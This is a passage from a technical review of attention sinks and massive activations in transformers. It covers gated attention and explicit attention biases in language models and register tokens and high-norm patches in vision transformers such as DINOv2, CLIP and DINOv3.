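Xinlei Chen and Zhuang Liu, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, also helped develop Dynamic Tanh. A follow-up, "Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers" (2025), lists M. Sun and Z. Liu as authors, almost certainly Mingjie Sun and Zhuang Liu. It is indirectly relevant because it also tries to do without the normalization that links massive activations to sinks.

Shangwen Sun and colleagues also reduced sinks without reducing massive activations. When they computed the training loss only at positions with at least about 1,000 tokens before them, the share of heads with a sink fell to 13.0%, while the largest activation rose tenfold. They conclude that sinks mainly help heads ignore distant text when nearby words are enough for a prediction. Some heads still had sinks, so the separation is less complete than in the normalization tests, but it shows that larger massive activations don't necessarily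 bring more sinks.

The feed-forward block was also unnecessary, since a model with only attention blocks still reached a largest value of 637 and had sinks in 73.9% of heads. The feed-forward amplifier found in trained Llama models produces large values efficiently, but attention blocks can also build them up gradually over many layers. Reducing the length of each head's keys from 128 to 8 had a bigger effect on sinks, leaving them in only 4.1% of heads, perhaps because short keys have too few dimensions to separate the sink's key from the others. This change also raised perplexity to 11.3.

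Ordinary training settings also affect activations and sinks. Without weight decay, which pulls a model's weights toward zero, the largest activation rose to 12,275 and the share of heads with a sink fell to 33.8%. Doubling the training text to 200 billion tokens lowered the largest activation to 1,848 and raised the share of heads with a sink to 63.3%. The exact numbers therefore depend on training length, although the gaps between the main designs are large.

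### Letting a head switch itself off

Gated attention multiplies a head's output by a number between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the token's current hidden state:

gated output = sigmoid(W_gate · h) × output

W_gate is a learned matrix and h is the token's normalized row. A gate close to zero makes the head's output close to zero regardless of where the head attends, so the head no longer needs a sink to do this.

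In the 7-billion-parameter experiments, gates of this kind removed most sinks and cut the largest activation to around 200. Fixed gates, which are learned but stay the same for every input, left 42.2% of heads with a sink. The model seems to need a way to turn a head down for some tokens but not others. A learnable key provides this because its logit depends on the query, so its share of the attention can vary from token to token. A constant added to the output is the same for every token, which would explain why the value-only bias failed in both GPT-2 and the 60-million-parameter models.

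Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced the gating design in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, and also found that it reduces massive activations and attention sinks and makes training more stable. According to a blog summary, *NeurIPS 2025 Best Paper Gated Attention*, they compared 30 variants in models with 1.7 billion and 15 billion parameters, and the best cut attention to the BOS token from 46.7% to 4.8%. These models were larger or trained on far more text than most of those above, so the result is less likely to be a quirk of small experiments.

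### A task that forces sinks

The retraining results suggest that softmax models use sinks to switch heads off, but they don't rule out a softmax model that works without sinks. In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, Ran-Milo (2026) proved that no such model can solve one simple task. Each sequence starts with a BOS token and contains one trigger token among other tokens with random content. The model must output the average of all the tokens since BOS, including the trigger, when it reaches the trigger, and zero everywhere else.

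The proof for a single attention layer goes roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that, away from the trigger, the model gives a substantial share of attention to ordinary tokens.
2. Its output there must be close to zero, so its value matrix must map many of those tokens to almost nothing.
3. At the trigger, the model has to average the same kinds of tokens. If the value matrix has erased the differences between them, it can't give the right answer.

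The attention must therefore go to BOS, which carries no content needed for the output. As the model's worst-case error approaches zero, the share of attention on BOS at every non-trigger position approaches 100%, with probability as close to one as desired. A layer with ReLU attention, where the weights don't have to sum to one, can solve the task perfectly with no attention on BOS. In Ran-Milo's experiments, trained softmax models developed sinks and ReLU models did not.

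The theorem is weaker for models with several layers. It guarantees a sink only in some layer at some position, and it covers stacks of attention layers without the feed-forward blocks of a real transformer. The argument extends to any attention mechanism in which the weights on the tokens always add up to at least some positive constant and adding a token never raises the weight of another. It does not cover the explicit bias, because the extra key can take nearly all the attention, which breaks the first condition. The theorem concerns only sinks, so it is compatible with the models above that have sinks but no massive activations.

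### Use in released models

In the two open-weight models that OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) covers, the learned number in each head's softmax is a simpler relative of the explicit bias. OpenAI describes it as "a learned bias in the denominator of the softmax", which amounts to one learned logit b with a zero value vector:

pᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / (exp(b) + exp(x₁) + … + exp(xₙ))

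Softmax-off-by-one is the case where b = 0. The 2024 design is more flexible because its extra logit depends on the query, while b is the same for every token a head processes. Gu lists Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash as another model with attention biases.

Alibaba's Qwen models use gating instead. Alibaba Cloud reports that the output gate in Qwen3-Next helps eliminate both attention sinks and massive activations. According to LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026), a post on joint work with the Qwen team, Qwen3.5 through Qwen3.8 kept gated attention and used it alongside Gated DeltaNet, a kind of layer that compresses earlier text into a fixed-size state. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an early preview of the Qwen4 design, also splits the running total into four parallel streams and uses gates to control how much each block reads from them and writes back.

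## Massive activations and register tokens in trained vision transformers

### High-norm patches and the register remedy

Most vision transformers process a class token along with the image patches, and its final features summarize the whole image. Every token can attend to every other, so no position has the advantage of the first token in a text model, which all later tokens can attend to. If an image model needs somewhere to put surplus attention, it has to select a suitable token in each image.

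Darcet and colleagues mainly studied the largest DINOv2 model, a 40-layer network from Meta that learned from images without labels. At its output, most patch tokens had feature vectors with norms between 0 and 100, but 2.37% had norms above 150. These high-norm tokens became distinct from the rest around layer 15 and appeared only after a third of training. Of six DINOv2 sizes, only the three largest had them. They tended to occur at patches that closely resembled their four neighbors, such as plain background.

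To find out what these tokens contained, the researchers froze the model and trained simple linear predictors on the features of single tokens:

| Task | High-norm token | Other patch token |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the patch's position (accuracy) | 22.8% | 41.7% |
| Reconstruct the patch's pixels (error) | 25.23 | 18.38 |
| Classify the image, ImageNet | 69.0% | 65.8% |
| Classify the image, aircraft models | 79.1% | 17.1% |
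| Classify the image, car models | 85.2% | 10.8% |

High-norm tokens hold less information about their own patch and more about the whole image than other tokens do. The difference in whole-image information is small on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes, but very large on the aircraft and car datasets. This led Darcet and colleagues to hypothesize that the model uses these tokens to store information about the whole image. They considered the storage itself harmless but saw its location as a problem, because it overwrites part of the image.

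Register tokens give the model extra tokens to use instead of image patches. Adding four registers increased computation by less than 2%, and the high-norm patches disappeared, leaving extreme norms only in the registers. In a test with a single register, aircraft models could be predicted from it with 71.1% accuracy, close to the 73.3% from high-norm patches in the same kind of model without registers.

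With register tokens, DINOv2's ImageNet accuracy rose from 84.3% to 84.8%, and its score on ADE20k, a test of labeling every pixel, rose from 46.6 to 47.9. The biggest gain was on LOST, a method that finds objects by comparing patch features. On one dataset, LOST's success rate rose from 35.3% to 55.4% with DINOv2, but fell slightly, from 38.8% to 37.1%, with OpenCLIP, a model trained to match images with captions.

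Darcet and colleagues traced the OpenCLIP result to the features that LOST used. The high-norm patches stood out in the model's keys and queries but not in its values, which were the input to LOST. Similarly, the first token of LLaMA3-8B has a key that attracts attention but a value vector with a small norm.

### Massive activations in image models

Mingjie Sun and colleagues looked for massive activations, which are individual huge values, in vision transformers. They found fewer than four per image in the ViT-L versions of CLIP and DINOv2, which have 24 layers and 1,024 features. These appeared in fixed features, as in language models, but the patches varied from image to image. MAE ViT-L, which was trained to reconstruct hidden patches, had none. Its feature 927 was large at every token, which makes it more like an outlier feature. DINOv2 ViT-S also had no massive activations, which is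 consistent with the absence of high-norm tokens in small DINOv2 models.

Massive activations also start later in vision transformers than in language models. They first appear at layer 13 of 24 in CLIP ViT-L, compared with layer 2 of 32 in LLaMA2-7B. A plausible reason is that an image model must first identify redundant patches, whereas the first token of a text can be identified immediately.

The researchers repeated their language-model edits on CLIP ViT-L. Setting the two largest activations to zero at layer 13 lowered ImageNet accuracy from 75.5% to 59.8%, while setting them to their means left it at 75.5%. Since the model needs these activations to maintain its accuracy, the result of the mean edit is good evidence that they act as constants. However, zeroing them hurts CLIP ViT-L much less than LLaMA2-7B, and the paper reports these edits for only one image model.

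In DINOv2-reg ViT-G, the largest DINOv2 model with registers, massive activations occurred only at register 3, one of the model's four registers. In the last layer, most of the class token's attention went to that register. So the registers moved the massive activations out of the image tokens but did not eliminate them. The GPT-2 model with a learnable sink token also still had massive activations, presumably for the same reason.

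### Replacing registers with constants

If registers store information about each image, a model should suffer when it loses that information. Mingjie Sun and colleagues ran DINOv2-reg on 10,000 ImageNet training images and averaged each register's features at the output of every layer. During testing, they overwrote all the registers at every layer with these averages. The registers then had the same content for every image:

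| DINOv2-reg model | Original accuracy | Registers fixed at their averages |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 81.9% | 81.7% |
| ViT-B | 84.8% | 85.0% |
| ViT-L | 86.3% | 86.2% |
| ViT-G | 87.0% | 87.0% |

They did the same with three MAE models, which have a dummy token that works like a single register. Accuracy stayed at 82.6%, 85.5% and 86.7%. This is weaker evidence than the ViT-G result, because the paper doesn't report what happens when the dummy token is removed, and accuracy would also have stayed the same if the token did nothing. In ViT-G, register 3 clearly matters to the attention.

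A fixed register is equivalent to an explicit attention bias. Other tokens interact with a register only through attention, where each head computes a key and a value from the register's features r:

k′ = W_K · norm(r)  and  v′ = W_V · norm(r)

Here norm is the normalization step, and W_K and W_V are the head's key and value matrices. If r is the same for every image, then k′ and v′ are too, and they enter the head's softmax and weighted sum just as the explicit bias's extra key and value do.

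Four fixed registers supply four such pairs per head. Before softmax divides by the total, together they contribute

Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ / √d) vⱼ

A single pair can match this for every query q only in special cases, such as when all four keys are equal or one register receives nearly all the attention. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, tested how close one token could come. They merged the four registers of DINOv2 ViT-L by taking, for each feature, the value with the largest magnitude. The merged register's contribution to the other tokens had a cosine similarity of 0.834 with that of the original four, so one token reproduced most of the effect but not all of it.

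An ordinary register is less closely equivalent to an explicit bias, because it attends to the patches and so changes with the image. Its keys and values also can't vary independently, since all the heads in a layer compute them from the same feature vector, and each layer's vector is the previous layer's plus whatever the blocks add. In a ViT-L model, an explicit bias has 2 × 1,024 free parameters per layer, or 49,152 in total, whereas a register has only the 1,024 in its starting vector.

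Mingjie Sun and colleagues conclude that a model with registers is functionally equivalent to one with explicit attention biases. Their derivation supports this for fixed registers, but a model trained with ordinary registers could learn to use them differently.

### Information that registers hold and information the model needs

Jiang and colleagues trained linear classifiers on single tokens from DINOv2 ViT-L. A trained register alone gave 83.1% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 73.3% for a central patch and 85.6% for the class token. A token that was the same for every image would give about 0.1%. So the 2024 paper overstates its finding when it describes registers as learning values independent of the input image. That may be true of their massive activations, but not of all their features.

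This result is compatible with the averaging test because a register can hold information about the image, as the classifier shows, that the model doesn't need for classifying it. A register that attends to patches will pick up some of their content whether or not anything later uses it. Massive activations may keep that content from spreading, as they seem to in language models, but a classifier trained on the register can still scale it back up.

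The information also seems to duplicate what the class token already has. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the class token and the average patch of DINOv2, with and without the four registers as extra input. Adding the registers changed accuracy from 82.28% to 82.12% in the small model, from 85.07% to 84.92% in the base model and from 86.62% to 86.74% in the large one.

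The main weakness of the averaging test is that it covered only classification. Segmentation and depth estimation depend on the features of individual patches, and registers might give those patches useful context, such as whether a scene is indoors. DINOv2 does better at both tasks when trained with registers, but this could be because the model no longer overwrites any patches. Repeating the averaging test on these tasks would help show which explanation is right.

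One later result appears to conflict with the test. Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, replaced registers with a mean in layer 8 of the small DINOv2 model. Replacing one register reduced the cosine similarity between the original and edited representations by about 0.01, but replacing two reduced it by about 0.50. In the test, fixing all four registers at every layer lowered the accuracy of a model of the same size by only 0.2 points.

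Varma and colleagues don't define the mean they used. If they averaged across tokens or features instead of averaging each register across images, the edit would have destroyed the constant that a register supplies, and the bias interpretation also predicts damage in that case. A large change in similarity also needn't mean a large change in accuracy, or vice versa.

Varma and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that splits a token's features into a few active components and rebuilds the token from them. Removing the registers' five strongest components reduced similarity by 48.17%, and removing the five weakest reduced it by 47.05%. The reduction hardly depended on which components were removed, and they suggest that registers have a stabilizing role unrelated to image content. Some of the reduction may come from the method, because the rebuilt tokens had a cosine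 similarity of only about 0.63 to the originals. These results don't show that the model needs the image information in its registers.

### Moving high-norm tokens after training

Jiang and colleagues also found how high-norm tokens arise. In OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, the largest patch norm jumps after the feed-forward block of layer 6, and the class token's attention concentrates soon afterwards. Fewer than ten neurons in that block are consistently very active at the high-norm patches. To find such neurons automatically, they averaged each neuron's activity at high-norm positions over many images and kept the most active ones. They used 10 of these "register neurons" in OpenCLIP and 45 in DINOv2 ViT-L. Similarly, in LLaMA2-7B, a few feed-forward neurons in an early layer produce the massive activations.

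They then moved each register neuron's activity by copying its highest value to a patch of their choice and setting it to zero everywhere else. The chosen patch became the high-norm token, and the class token's attention moved there too. Doing this with random neurons had little effect, even with equally large values. This is strong evidence that the register neurons determine where the sinks form.

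Moving a high-norm token onto a patch also erases the patch's content. CLIP often misclassifies an object when the name of another object is written on it. On about 1,000 such images, the text caused a misclassification 50.5% of the time. When Jiang and colleagues moved the high-norm tokens onto the text, the rate fell to 7.5%, about the same as when they covered the text with the average pixel color. High-norm tokens therefore lack local information partly because the process that creates them removes it, not only because they form on patches that contain little information.

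The same edit can add a register to a model that never trained with one. Jiang and colleagues appended a token of zeros and redirected the register neurons' activity to it. They compared this "test-time register" with trained registers in DINOv2 ViT-L:

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | ADE20k segmentation | Depth error | LOST success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No registers | 86.3% | 48.2 | 0.387 | 32.2% |
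| Four trained registers | 86.7% | 49.1 | 0.382 | 56.2% |
| One test-time register | 86.3% | 49.1 | 0.378 | 53.8% |

The test-time register provides nearly all the benefit on tasks that depend on patches, so most of that benefit doesn't require training with registers. But a classifier trained on this register alone reaches 84.5% on ImageNet, so it too holds global information. These scores don't distinguish the bias reading from the memory reading.

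In OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, Jiang and colleagues set the register neurons to zero everywhere, without moving their activity, which cut ImageNet accuracy from 71.3% to 55.6%. They then gave each head an explicit attention bias, using the average key and value of a test-time register over 1,000 images. Accuracy returned to 71.3%, and no high-norm tokens appeared in any layer.

This is the best evidence for the bias reading in image models, because it shows both that the model depends on what the neurons produce and that a constant key and value can replace it. Jiang and colleagues call the method preliminary. They tested it on one model and only on classification, so it has the same limitation as the averaging test.

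### Differences between models

Baxevanakis and colleagues reproduced most of the original findings for the largest DINOv2 model, but some don't hold for other models. High-norm tokens also appear in small models such as OpenCLIP-B and DeiT3-S. OpenCLIP-B has at least as many as the much larger OpenCLIP-H, so size alone doesn't explain them.

They also found that in DINOv2-L, a patch could dominate the last layer's attention map while its output had an ordinary norm. This may partly reflect where they measured the norms. Mingjie Sun and colleagues found that the massive activations of DINOv2 ViT-L are present in late layers but gone from the final output, and Jiang and colleagues found that the maximum norm drops in the last layer. The last layer's attention is computed from the previous layer's output, where the patch may still have had a high norm. Measuring the norms there would show whether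 a patch can attract that much attention without a high norm.

High-norm tokens don't always hold more global information either. In OpenCLIP-B, classifying ImageNet images from high-norm tokens gives 69.48% accuracy, compared with 59.22% from other patches. But in PVT-b2, which shrinks its grid of patches in stages, high-norm tokens give 63.54%, compared with 69.29% from other patches. The memory interpretation therefore doesn't hold for every model, even if it describes some well.

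### Registers and attention biases in DINOv3

Meta compared registers with an explicit attention bias while developing a 7-billion-parameter model. According to *DINOv3* (2025), the team trained four versions for 150,000 steps each. One added a learned constant vector to the attention output, a design that had failed to remove massive activations in GPT-2.

| Design | ImageNet accuracy | ADE20k segmentation | High-norm patches |
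|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.4% | 53.2 | Present |
| Four registers | 86.6% | 53.0 | Eliminated |
| Explicit attention bias | 86.5% | 52.7 | Reduced, some remain |
| Constant added to output | 86.3% | 52.2 | No clear outliers, but higher norms overall |

Meta chose registers for the final model, citing their better performance. But the score differences are small, and the standard version did best on segmentation. The maps of patch norms are a clearer reason for the choice.

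The explicit bias did not fully replace registers here, although a constant key and value had been enough to repair a trained OpenCLIP. The explicit bias also disappointed Owen and colleagues in their one-billion-parameter language model. A model can seemingly work with a constant bias without reliably learning to use one during training. The *DINOv3* comparison measured whole patches, though, so it doesn't show which versions had massive activations in the strict sense.

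Registers also left another kind of large value in place. In the 7-billion-parameter models, a few features became very large at every patch of every image, and kept growing with depth and during training. These are closer to outlier features than to massive activations. Penalizing them during training hurt performance, but removing them afterwards made little difference. The pattern is nearly the reverse for massive activations. Removing them from the trained LLaMA2-7B is disastrous, but some small language models trained with an explicit bias do equally well without them.
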